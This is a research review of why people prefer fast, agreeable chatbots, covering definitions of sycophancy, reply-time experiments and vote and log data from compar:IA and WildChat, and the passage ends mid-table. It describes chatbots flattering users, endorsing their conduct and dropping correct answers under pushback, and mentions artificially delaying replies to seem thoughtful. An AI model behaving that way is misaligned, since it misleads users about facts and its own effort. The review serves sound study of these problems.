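# Why people like quick and agreeable chatbots, and how training on approval leads to flattery

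## What counts as a responsive or agreeable chatbot, and how is liking it measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. People ask them about homework, computer code and their private lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found about 38,000 requests for personal advice among 639,000 conversations, or roughly 6%.

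Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and public websites rank chatbots by users' votes. The qualities people like in a reply therefore influence how later chatbots behave. People may be rewarding speed and agreement, but the everyday words for these qualities, "responsive" and "agreeable", are too vague to measure.

### Four meanings of "agreeable"

Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner at the last minute for the second time in a month. The user left the friend out of a group holiday in return, and now the friend is upset. The user asks whether leaving her out was fair. One chatbot replies that anyone would be fed up, that the user did the right thing and that a real friend would have turned up. Another replies that two cancellations in a month must hurt, then asks whether the friend gave a reason and how she sees being left out of the holiday.

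Most people would call the first reply the agreeable one, though the second is also kind and takes the user's feelings seriously. "Agreeable" can mean at least four different things.

| What the reply does | In the quarrel | When it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Friendly, patient wording | Never on tone alone |
| Validation of feelings | Two cancellations must hurt | It feeds the anger instead of acknowledging it |
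| Endorsement of conduct | Leaving the friend out was right | The verdict goes beyond what the chatbot knows |
| Giving way on facts | The user insists that the booking rules forbid another guest, and the chatbot drops its correct reading of them | The user has offered no new evidence |

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the merits of the case support. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a reply sycophantic only if three conditions all hold. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering picture of themselves. Second, the reply moves toward that cue. Third, the move reduces the reply's accuracy or independence of judgement, for instance because the reply skips a correction, overstates its certainty or leaves out a relevant alternative.

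The first reply to the quarrel fails this test because the user hinted at being in the right and the chatbot agreed, confidently judging a friend whose side it had never heard. The second reply acknowledges the hurt without giving up sound judgement. If the user had pasted in a message in which the friend admitted skipping dinner for a better party, some agreement might have been correct. A chatbot is likewise right to revise its answer in light of new evidence, but if it does so because the user asked "are you sure?", it is giving way to pushback, which means a user's objection to an answer, with or without new evidence. Li and colleagues have tried their test on only 48 items, and its third condition still depends on someone's view of what sound judgement would have been.

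In ordinary English, "sycophancy" also implies a motive. Several of the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe insincere praise offered to gain an advantage. A chatbot can be sycophantic without such a motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attributes the behaviour of chatbots to training data, training objectives and design choices.

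Sycophancy is easiest to identify when a question has a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when the question doesn't include the user's opinion. A model that gets the question wrong even without that opinion may simply lack the information.

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, there is no agreed correct answer to check the reply against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term social sycophancy for such cases, meaning sycophancy about the user's conduct, feelings or self-image. It can take the form of disagreement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it contradicts their words but tells them what they hoped to hear. To measure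 social sycophancy, the researchers take the replies that explicitly judge the user's action, calculate the share that approve, and compare it with the share among human answers. Those answers came mostly from Reddit users and advice columnists, so "too much" approval means more than these people would give, and the researchers acknowledge that this standard probably reflects American norms.

The four meanings give different results when researchers measure them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions, including a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version. Both versions validated users in 94% of replies, so counting validation alone would not distinguish them. The strong version accepted the user's framing of the situation in 72% of replies, against 59% for the mild one. Naveed and Fain also presented the same conflicts from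 each side in turn. The strong version told both sides that they were in the right in 63% of cases, against 41% for the mild one.

Readers distinguish between these behaviours too. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and complained that researchers had not studied how people perceive it. Rehani and colleagues have since asked participants to read conversations and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In two samples of just under 300 people, participants trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25), while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These participants were judging replies to somebody else, and being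 flattered oneself may feel quite different.

All this makes reported rates hard to compare. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier results in which some models agreed with users' views in more than 90% of cases, and models abandoned their initial answer for the user's in 58% of cases. The first figure measures agreement with opinions, while the second measures how often models give in to pushback.

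### Quick or attentive

"Responsive" can mean quick to reply, as when a friend answers a long, unhappy message with a thumbs-up within seconds. It can also mean attentive to what the person said, as when a friend doesn't reply until the next morning but has understood the problem.

Reply time is the time between sending a message and receiving the answer. Perceived responsiveness is the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about you, and it has nothing to do with speed. Researchers can measure reply time with a clock, but they have to ask users about perceived responsiveness.

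Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it, so reply time can be measured to the first word or to the last. If an answer starts after two seconds and ends after twenty, its reply time is two seconds by the first measure and twenty by the second. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measures to the last piece in its study of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. The timing starts when the site's server contacts the model's provider and leaves out the time the text takes to reach the visitor's screen. Longer answers take longer to finish, so a fair comparison of times to the last word has to allow for length.

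### What a conversation log can show

A conversation log is a stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote, usually with the times. WildChat, one of the largest public collections, comes from people who received free access to ChatGPT after agreeing to the anonymous collection of their chats. Its logs include when the provider created each reply, when the full reply arrived, and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, but no ratings.

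Such records capture what people did, rather than what they remember or are willing to admit, and they cover far more people than a laboratory study could. *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) makes this case for web search logs, then gives the standard warning that the same behavior can have different explanations. A person who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have found nothing useful or may have read the answer on the page itself, and the log looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a user who stops writing after the chatbot's first reply about the quarrel may be content, unconvinced, or writing an angry message to the friend.

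Chat logs leave out much of what matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a user who seems to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) lists prior knowledge, motivation and later learning among the things missing from public logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) notes that scrambled addresses can make one person who changes devices look like two, or several people who share a connection look like one, and that researchers cannot tell which conversation was a user's last.

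Wellbeing is even harder to measure. The participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shared their chats because they believed that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Even in this study, the researchers had mostly the chats and the participants' own accounts, without diagnoses or mental health outcomes, and the chats often covered only part of a person's history.

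Ordinary logs also don't show what would have happened otherwise, because they have no comparison group. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the user would have asked instead. The operator can create a comparison group by randomly assigning users to different versions of a service, and Dumais and colleagues therefore treat such experiments as a separate kind of log study. Chen and colleagues had something close to this on compar:IA, where a random draw helped decide whether a visitor got a new answer or a stored one.

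### Five ways to score a reply

In a survey, participants read a reply or hold a conversation and then rate it on a numbered scale. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate the quality of the response and how likely they were to use the model again, each from 1 to 7.

In a blind vote, a user compares two answers from unnamed models. On compar:IA, a visitor types one prompt, sees two answers side by side, and picks one or declares them equal. The site then reveals the models' names. A vote that picks a winner is a decisive vote. In a thumbs rating, the user rates a single answer by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down inside the chat product. On Claude's website, pressing either button also shares the conversation with Anthropic.

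Continuation means that the user sends another message after an answer. It doesn't directly measure satisfaction, since the message may be a complaint. The last measure is the outcome after use, meaning what happened to the user's work, knowledge, health or relationships.

Many users give no feedback. In the compar:IA data, after Chen and colleagues had removed automated traffic, visitors cast a final vote in 36% of conversations, gave at least one message a thumbs rating in 13% and asked a second question in 22%. More than half of the conversations therefore had neither a vote nor a thumbs rating, and users who give feedback may differ from those who don't.

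The two replies to the quarrel could easily rank differently on different measures. The user might rate the first reply 7 out of 7, choose it in a blind vote and press thumbs-up, but not continue the conversation, because the reply gives a verdict and leaves nothing more to ask. The second reply loses the vote, but it ends with a question, so the user answers and the conversation continues. If the user then rings the friend and they make up, the second reply also has the better outcome.

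Votes can also miss the effect of speed. Chen and colleagues point out that delaying both answers cannot change which one wins, even if the delay discourages the visitor from asking anything else.

Naveed and Fain found that people who discussed policy questions with a version of the model that put accuracy first rated it lower than its more agreeable counterparts, but exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 rounds per discussion, against 3.38 for the model without special instructions). In a separate writing task, the final emails were of similar quality whichever version gave the feedback. The message counts call for some caution because the participants were paid, had a set task and were limited to seven rounds.

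Trust also comes in two kinds. Performance trust is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust is the belief that it is honest and well-meaning. Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust by asking whether the model was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. They measured moral trust with six words, including "truthful", "genuine" and "considerate". A person can have one kind without the other, as when they trust a pocket calculator to be accurate but have no view on whether it is honest. Both kinds are beliefs the user holds about the system, and either can be mistaken.

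Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, in mood, health and relationships, over a longer period than one conversation. Few studies measure it. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed it by asking participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". Their answers show whether they intended to repair a relationship, but not whether they went on to apologize.

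### What people say they want

Researchers can also ask people what they want from AI in general, instead of asking about specific replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents imagined telling an AI model how to behave and described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and the behaviour they did not want.

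Respondents named truthfulness most often, at 49%. A group of values covering helpfulness, friendship and love followed at 23%, and usefulness and politeness had 22% each. Some respondents (18%) objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Of the 15% who raised the subject of whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. One respondent wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", while others asked it to keep its distance.

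The 49% counts only people who mentioned truthfulness, and those who left it out may still expect it. Respondents wrote about 40 words each, in a survey of some twenty questions that took a median of 13 minutes, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the results as "top of mind" preferences. Those who mentioned truthfulness did not all mean the same thing by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, and others wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. The coding scheme covered broad values but left out details of service such as brevity, so the results cannot show how many respondents care about a quick reply. Respondents were also asked for "core principles", which put them in the position of writing rules for everyone, a different position from that of a user who has just fallen out with a friend.

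## Do people in experiments prefer quicker replies?

Experiments can directly test whether people care about speed, because researchers can change how long a reply takes without changing its wording. Some of the clearest evidence comes from conversations between people.

### Quick replies between people

In conversation, people usually start speaking about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, which is too fast for deliberate control. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 people, most of whom had never met. Participants rated each conversation, then watched the recording and marked how connected they had felt at each moment. When the gaps were shorter, they enjoyed the conversation more and felt closer to their partner. Their partner's speed mattered more than their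 own. Close friends also felt more connected at moments when replies came faster.

Getting on well may make two people answer each other quickly, so the recordings cannot show whether quick replies cause connection or result from it. To test this, the researchers took short clips from six of the conversations and changed only the gaps, cutting them to a fifth of their length or doubling them. The 450 people who heard the clips thought the speakers were enjoying themselves more and were more connected in the shortened versions than in the lengthened ones. Listeners evidently treat speed as a sign of connection, even when they are only overhearing a conversation.

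When people talk to each other, it is reasonable to infer from a quick reply that the other person was listening, since it is hard to answer at once otherwise. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who behaved more like good listeners also answered faster. Strangers find long silences awkward but friends do not, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*.

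Quicker replies have an advantage even in written messaging, where a reply can take minutes or hours. Hart, VanEpps and colleagues (2026), in *Speed Is a Signal*, analysed about 11.66 million exchanges on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Compared with the quickest replies, the odds of getting the job were about 29% lower for replies after 6 to 10 minutes and about 46% lower for replies after 31 to 60 minutes. According to George Mason University's *Why quick responders have the edge on the job hunt* (2026), the gap remained when the customer had contacted only one freelancer, so competitors replying first cannot be the only reason for it.

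Good freelancers may also reply faster, so the marketplace data cannot fully separate the effect of speed from that of quality. In one of their experiments, Hart and colleagues asked 901 people to imagine writing to a photographer who replied within ten minutes, the next morning or after four days. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to hire the photographer averaged 5.79 for a reply within ten minutes, 5.39 for one the next morning and 4.10 for one after four days. They also thought the photographer was warmer and more competent when the reply came sooner.

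The content of the message mattered far more than its speed. In another experiment, a neutral reply after two days received a rating of 4.35, while a reply after one hour that suggested the photographer would not listen received 2.24. People seem to treat speed partly as a clue to how attentive someone will be later, and a quick reply loses most of its value when the message suggests that the person will be inattentive.

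In another experiment, closer to the case of a chatbot, participants imagined getting a reply from a web designer. The reply was either an ordinary email or an automatic response, and it came either within an hour or after two days.

| Type of reply | Within an hour | After two days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Automatic response | 4.55 | 4.05 |

In these figures, the automatic response gained more from speed than the ordinary email did, which contradicts George Mason University's report that speed brought no benefit when participants suspected automation. Even so, the fast automatic response did worse than a personal reply that took two days. People apparently expect a machine to be quick and give a quick one little credit for personal attention.

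### Four accounts of reply time

There are four main explanations of why reply time affects what people think of an answer, and they lead to different predictions about chatbots.

| Account | Prediction for a slower chatbot |
|---|---|
| Speed is a sign of competence | Users think it less capable, even if the answer is the same |
| Delay is a sign of thought | Users think the answer more careful, especially on a hard task |
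| Visible work raises value | Users value the answer more if they can see the work going on, but not if they face a blank screen |
| Waiting is a cost | Users like it less the longer they wait, whatever they think of the answer |

The idea about visible work comes from Buell and Norton (2011), who found that people can prefer a website that makes them wait while it shows the work it is doing to one that returns the same results at once. They called this effect the "labor illusion".

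For decades, software designers have treated waiting as a burden on users. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, summarise the usual rules of thumb: a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. In web search, people notice delays of more than about a second and favour the page that loads faster, even if the contents are identical.

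More than one of these explanations can apply to the same wait, since a user may take a twenty-second pause as a sign of thought and still resent it.

Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that slowness lowered people's trust in predictions from algorithms but not in predictions from other people. One plausible reason is that people think prediction is hard for a person and easy for a computer, so a slow computer seems to be having trouble. This finding is hard to apply to chatbots because they are computer programs that write like people.

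### Experiments with older chatbots

Early chatbot experiments gave contradictory results. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, contrast two of them. Moon reported in 1999 that information from a computer was more persuasive when it arrived after 5 to 10 seconds than after 0 to 1 or 13 to 18. Holtgraves and colleagues reported in 2007 that people thought a bot was more conscientious and outgoing when it answered after one second than after ten. Bots at the time mostly used prepared replies, so their users had less reason than today's to think a pause improved the answer.

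Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster is Not Always Better*, started from the theory that people treat computers as social partners. In an online customer-service experiment, they compared a bot that replied almost instantly with one that paused longer when its reply or the preceding message was more complex. The pauses made the bot seem more human, strengthened people's sense of being in contact with someone (social presence), and raised their satisfaction with the whole conversation.

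A laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, published in 2022, suggested that the effect of a delay depends on whether users have used chatbots before. The 202 participants asked a chatbot to find them a cheaper mobile phone plan. The chatbot followed the same prepared dialogue for everyone, but it replied to some participants in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and to others after 2.3 seconds on average. About half of the participants had never used a chatbot. For them, the delay raised social presence, the sense of human contact, by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale, but for experienced users it lowered it by 0.51 points.

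Novices and people who had used chatbots before differed mainly in how they saw the instant bot, which seemed cold to novices and normal to the others. Both groups rated the delayed bot almost the same. The delay affected people's intention to use the bot only indirectly, through social presence. If this explanation is right, the advantage of an artificial pause should shrink as chatbots become familiar, and the 2018 results may no longer apply to most people.

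Age may matter as well. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, asked 160 people in Taiwan to chat with a companion bot for five days. The bot ran on an early version of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, so it was not scripted but was far weaker than current chatbots. One group received quick replies, in about 3 seconds according to the paper's summary but under 0.1 seconds according to its methods section. The other group waited a random 10 to 60 seconds.

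| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Quick replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, ages 18–23 | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Satisfaction, ages 56–81 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| Intention to use, ages 18–23 | 4.33 | 3.43 |
| Intention to use, ages 56–81 | 4.73 | 4.64 |

Wang and Lo's data don't fully support their conclusion that older adults prefer delayed replies. The delay clearly put off the young participants. Older participants reported slightly higher satisfaction with delayed replies, but no greater wish to use the bot, and the difference in satisfaction was small enough to be chance in groups of 47 and 36 people. The design may also have made slow replies more bearable than usual, because every message drew four replies from four different characters, which is a lot to read.

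Other researchers have tried to make the wait more acceptable. Kim and colleagues showed 214 people a video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot that answered instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20. Longer waits lowered satisfaction, but less so when animated dots suggested that the bot was typing. Participants were watching someone else's booking, and the video lasted 52 seconds with instant replies but just over three minutes with the slowest, so boredom may explain some of the dissatisfaction. In a second experiment, about a service failure, a moderate delay combined with emotional support improved people's opinion of the bot.

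In *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024), 194 participants judged a chatbot that replied either instantly or after a pause that depended on the length of the answer, with or without a message justifying the timing. The message raised trust when replies were instant and had no effect when they were delayed. Perhaps a pause before a long answer seems natural, but people wonder where the answer came from when it appears at once.

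### Experiments with language models

The experiment by Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. The 240 participants were American adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advisory ones, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest then streamed at the same rate for everyone. While they waited, participants saw only a pulsing cursor.

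Afterwards they rated the answers on seven qualities. Average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 out of 7 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Participants also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). According to the paper's abstract, answers were also rated more useful after 20 seconds than after 2, but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. Delay did not reliably affect ratings for clarity, relevance, understanding, trustworthiness or whether the answers met expectations.

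These effects are small, and testing seven qualities makes it more likely that at least one effect appeared by chance. After a common correction for this, the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if delay had no effect) would be borderline, and the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not be statistically significant. The results are better evidence that people tolerate a wait of several seconds than that they enjoy one.

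Their behaviour supports that reading. Participants sent about as many messages when replies took 20 seconds as when they took 2. The kind of task made more difference, with people sending an average of 6.2 messages in the creative tasks and 5.1 in the advisory ones. Only 27% of the 2-second group noticed any delay, compared with 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45% wrote that it made little or no difference to them, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

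The participants all earned a fixed payment for finishing the study and had no deadline, so they had a reason to stay that ordinary users lack. Field records from compar:IA and WildChat are therefore a useful check.

Spoken conversation gave a very different result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model wrote the characters' lines during the conversation, and the characters began to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

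When nothing filled the silence before a reply, participants found the slowest characters less engaging and less competent than the fastest, felt more awkward with them, and were less willing to talk to them again. At the end, 57% chose as their favourite a character that had answered after 1.5 seconds, and 61% chose as their least favourite one that had taken 6.5 seconds. Participants all met the same characters, but each character's speed varied from one participant to another, so the characters' personalities cannot explain the pattern.

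Maslych and colleagues also tried two ways of filling the silence. In some conversations the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", and in others a loading symbol turned above its head with a processing sound. The human-like filler made 4- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but did not reliably improve engagement, competence or any of the other ratings. The loading symbol had no reliable effect on anything, including how long the wait seemed. Still, 65% of participants ranked the human-like filler as their first choice for future use.

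### Why the results conflict

The results seem to conflict partly because "delay" meant different lengths of time in different experiments. The slow bot in Karlsruhe answered after 2.3 seconds, close to the fastest group in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The Karlsruhe experiment compared a fraction of a second with two seconds, and the other compared two seconds with nine, so they don't contradict each other. The companion bot in Taiwan sometimes took a full minute, much longer than a natural pause in conversation.

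People also judge a wait against other waits they have experienced. The virtual reality participants experienced all three speeds within about an hour and could hardly avoid comparing them. Those who used GPT-4o experienced only one, and someone who waits nine seconds for every answer may soon consider that normal. This difference in design would make speed look more important in the first experiment than in the second, even if both groups had the same tastes.

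People tolerate delays less in speech than in text. They are used to gaps of a fifth of a second when they talk, so a character that stares at them in silence for 6.5 seconds seems very strange. In a text chat, people are used to waiting while the other person types, and they can use the time to reread the question or plan the next one. A few of the people who waited nine seconds for GPT-4o said they did this.

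The type of task is another popular explanation, and a sensible one, because a pause that suits a question about a difficult career decision would be irritating after a request for opening hours. But there is little direct evidence for it. Tan and colleagues varied both the task and the delay in their experiment, and delay had much the same effect on ratings for creative work as for advice. Both tasks were fairly demanding, though, and the experiment didn't test a twenty-second wait for a simple fact.

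Expectations probably explain more. In Karlsruhe, experienced users thought an instant reply was normal and novices did not, although both groups used the same bot. Some chatbots now offer a choice between a fast mode and a slower one that reasons for longer to improve accuracy. Their users have good reason to associate a longer wait with a better answer, while people who chatted with a scripted bot in 2018 did not.

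What users see during the wait seems to matter, but these experiments test the labor illusion only weakly. Typing dots and loading symbols show that a system is busy, but they don't show its work. The people who used GPT-4o saw even less, and some of them still assumed the wait meant the AI was deliberating.

The software requested each answer as soon as the participant pressed send, then held the text back until the assigned time had passed. People who waited nine seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful, even though the same model had produced them with no extra reasoning. Tan and colleagues warn that a company could use this method to make a chatbot seem to reason more than it does.

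## What do conversation logs show about waiting?

Ordinary users, unlike paid participants, can leave whenever they like, so their behaviour is a better guide to how much waiting puts people off. But it is harder to interpret, because the length of their wait depends on the question and the answer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France and later for a plan to pay off debts. The first answer takes a second, while the plan takes forty seconds, runs to two pages and prompts three more questions. The wait itself didn't prompt those questions, but in a simple comparison, slow answers would seem to make people more interested.

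On compar:IA, the French comparison site, length alone could make slow answers look popular even if everybody hated waiting. Long answers take longer to write, and Chen and colleagues estimate that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival is 14 percentage points more likely to win a decisive vote than one of equal length. Models that reason before they answer make the problem worse, since they are often both slower and better.

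The bias can also work in the opposite direction. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered programmers two code suggestions at a time while they worked. The longer the suggestions took, the less often programmers accepted either one, even though typical waits were only a second or two. Perhaps the programmers lost patience and kept typing, but difficult code may also take longer to generate and be more likely to be wrong.

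To get around this, Chen and colleagues looked for cases where something other than the question changed the timing. They found a lottery and busy days on compar:IA, and busy hours on ChatGPT.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warned that visitors might think faster answers were more fluent or reliable, and might rate slow models lower regardless of what the models wrote.

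In March 2026 the site began storing first answers to save money. When a visitor typed an opening prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to reuse a stored answer or ask the model for a new one, which streamed onto the screen. It chose separately for each of the two models, so a visitor could see a new answer beside a stored one.

The developers wanted stored answers to look like fresh ones, so their code released the text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. A server fault cut each pause short whenever the other answer produced text. As a result, the median stored answer finished in 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same prompts took 4.3 seconds. Visitors usually saw one complete block of text next to an answer that a model was still writing.

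Stored answers won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes in which they faced a fresh answer. Chen and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt, using all 1,005 decisive votes in the lottery. Showing an answer at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 34.

For 265 texts, the records include decisive votes on both the streamed original and the stored copy. The same texts won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once, so wording cannot explain the penalty. The comparison is not fully random, because different people saw the two versions at different times, though the copy typically appeared within an hour of the original. The penalty was still 24.7 points without prompts that depended on the date, so stale information is not the reason either.

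Voters can attach optional labels to explain their choice. They described the stored answers as worse in substance, even when the words were identical.

| Label | Same prompt, shown at once | Identical text, shown at once |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21.0 points less often | 23.2 points less often |
| Superficial | 12.7 points more often | 12.2 points more often |
| Incorrect | 8.0 points more often | 7.0 points more often |

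The speed at which a text appears does not change how complete it is, so voters probably chose some of these labels afterward to justify their votes. A voter who has already picked the other answer needs a reason, and "superficial" is an easy one to give. The labels do not show that anyone thought a particular fact was wrong.

A stored answer might also lose only because the answer beside it is visibly being generated. Thumbs ratings can help test this because each one applies to a single answer. When both answers were fresh, each received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a stored answer beside a fresh one, and 1.4 points lower for a stored answer beside another stored one. The contrast between stored and fresh answers therefore explains only part of the penalty.

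One explanation is the labor illusion, in which readers see the unfolding text as work. The other is that streamed text is easier to follow, while people skim a finished block. Chen and colleagues cannot separate the two, but they propose an experiment that could. All participants would see answers at the same set of speeds, and half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If knowing this weakened the penalty, readers had been rewarding apparent effort. If it made no difference, easier reading would be the better explanation.

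The lottery is limited evidence about the effect of speed. The site shows nothing until both models have started to answer, so a visitor with one stored and one fresh answer still had to wait for the fresh one to begin. The difference was in how the text appeared after that. A stored answer also left no time to read along, so the effect of speed can't be separated from the effect of losing streaming.

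The prompts were unusual too. An answer could enter the lottery only if someone had recently given the same model the same prompt, and the ten most common prompts supplied 62% of the answers. Many prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and others were longer exercises that visitors had copied word for word. Visitors had chosen the pair of models themselves for 81% of these answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that such pairs supply only 19% of decisive votes on the site. These patterns look like groups of students working through the same task.

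Trivial questions cannot fully explain the penalty. If two answers both name Paris, a voter has little except appearance to go on, but the estimated penalty was 48 points for answers of more than 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300. Although the estimates for separate lengths are imprecise, they don't suggest that the penalty disappears when there is more to judge.

Most visitors in the lottery did not vote. Across all answers, including those that nobody voted on, showing answers immediately lowered the share that won by 1.5 points, from 11.2%, and raised the share that lost by 2.3 points, from 11.0%.

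### Slow days as a natural experiment

Companies that run language models serve many customers from the same computers. If demand is high on a Tuesday, a model may take twice as long to write an answer of the same length as it did on Monday. Neither the user nor the question caused the delay. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because circumstances vary the wait much as an experimenter would.

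A flaw in how compar:IA's server handled waiting added to the variation. Until October 2026, one slow model could hold up other visitors' requests.

Chen and colleagues compared the time each answer took with the usual time for that model, month and amount of text. They then used how slow the model was for other visitors that day to estimate how much of the delay came from congestion. They compared models within the same day, so a school holiday that changed who visited the site would not distort the result.

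On congested days, visitors asked questions of about the same length and had about as much experience with the site as on other days. But the models wrote somewhat less reasoning before answering, so the delay may not have been the only thing that changed.

The data covered 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh, with a median wait of 26 seconds for the slower one. Slow answers were not detectably more likely to win in the 80,205 decisive votes. When congestion doubled the wait, the effect on an answer's chance of winning was plausibly between a 5.4 percentage point loss and a 1.4 point gain. This range nearly rules out a reward for slowness but is consistent with a modest penalty. An alternative analysis that ignored which model was on the left did find a penalty.

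Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found higher ratings for thoughtfulness after longer waits. The results may differ because they delayed only the first word, while congestion can also slow the rest of the reply. People may take a pause before someone speaks as a sign of thought, but not slow speech.

Waiting had a clearer effect on whether visitors asked a second question. They did so in 23.1% of conversations, and that share fell by 1.8 percentage points each time the wait grew by a factor of about 2.7 (one log unit). Doubling the wait would therefore lower the share by about 1.3 points, from 231 second questions per thousand conversations to about 218.

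This average is misleading, because most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

| Conversations, ordered by slowness | Median wait | Share asking a second question |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the tenth | Within half a point of the fastest tenth |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points below the fastest tenth |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points below the fastest tenth |

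The effect of doubling the wait therefore depends on how long the wait was to begin with. The estimates imply no measurable loss when it goes from half the usual time to the usual time, but a loss of about 3.5 points when it goes from twice the usual time to four times.

The evidence for this bend is weaker than that for the average. It comes from comparisons that adjust for the model, the topic and the length of the answer but include every kind of delay, even delays connected with the content. Delays from congestion alone give a similar average, a loss of 2.0 points per log unit, but with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. A typical rise in congestion lengthened waits by only about 10%, which is too little to show what happens after two minutes. Very long waits plausibly drive people away, but the natural experiment doesn't test this directly.

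When Chen and colleagues compared the same visitor's faster and slower conversations, the slower ones still led to fewer second questions, by 1.5 points per log unit, so the drop isn't explained by impatient visitors happening to use slow models. Visitors who had already asked a second question were also less likely to ask another after a slow reply. Slow replies had no clear effect on whether people came back to the site within a week, so they seem to discourage the next question more than a return visit.

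### Waiting in everyday ChatGPT use

Visitors to compar:IA know that they are comparing models, whereas WildChat's users wanted help from ChatGPT and dealt with one model at a time. Chen and colleagues analysed 4.4 million WildChat replies from April 2023 to July 2025. The median wait was 6 seconds, and users sent another message after 39.2% of the replies.

The researchers measured congestion by the hour and compared models used in the same hour, because busy hours also attract different people with different requests. When congestion caused the slowness, each unit of it lowered the chance of another message by 1.8 percentage points. A unit is close to a log unit except for very short waits. The effect varied a lot between groups.

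| WildChat replies | Effect of one unit of slowness, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.4 |
| First reply in a conversation | −1.2 | −3.4 to +1.0 |
| Later replies | −3.6 | −5.4 to −1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 models | −1.9 | −2.3 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4-class models and o1 | +1.3 | −1.4 to +4.0 |
| Users in the United States | +1.4 | −2.1 to +4.9 |

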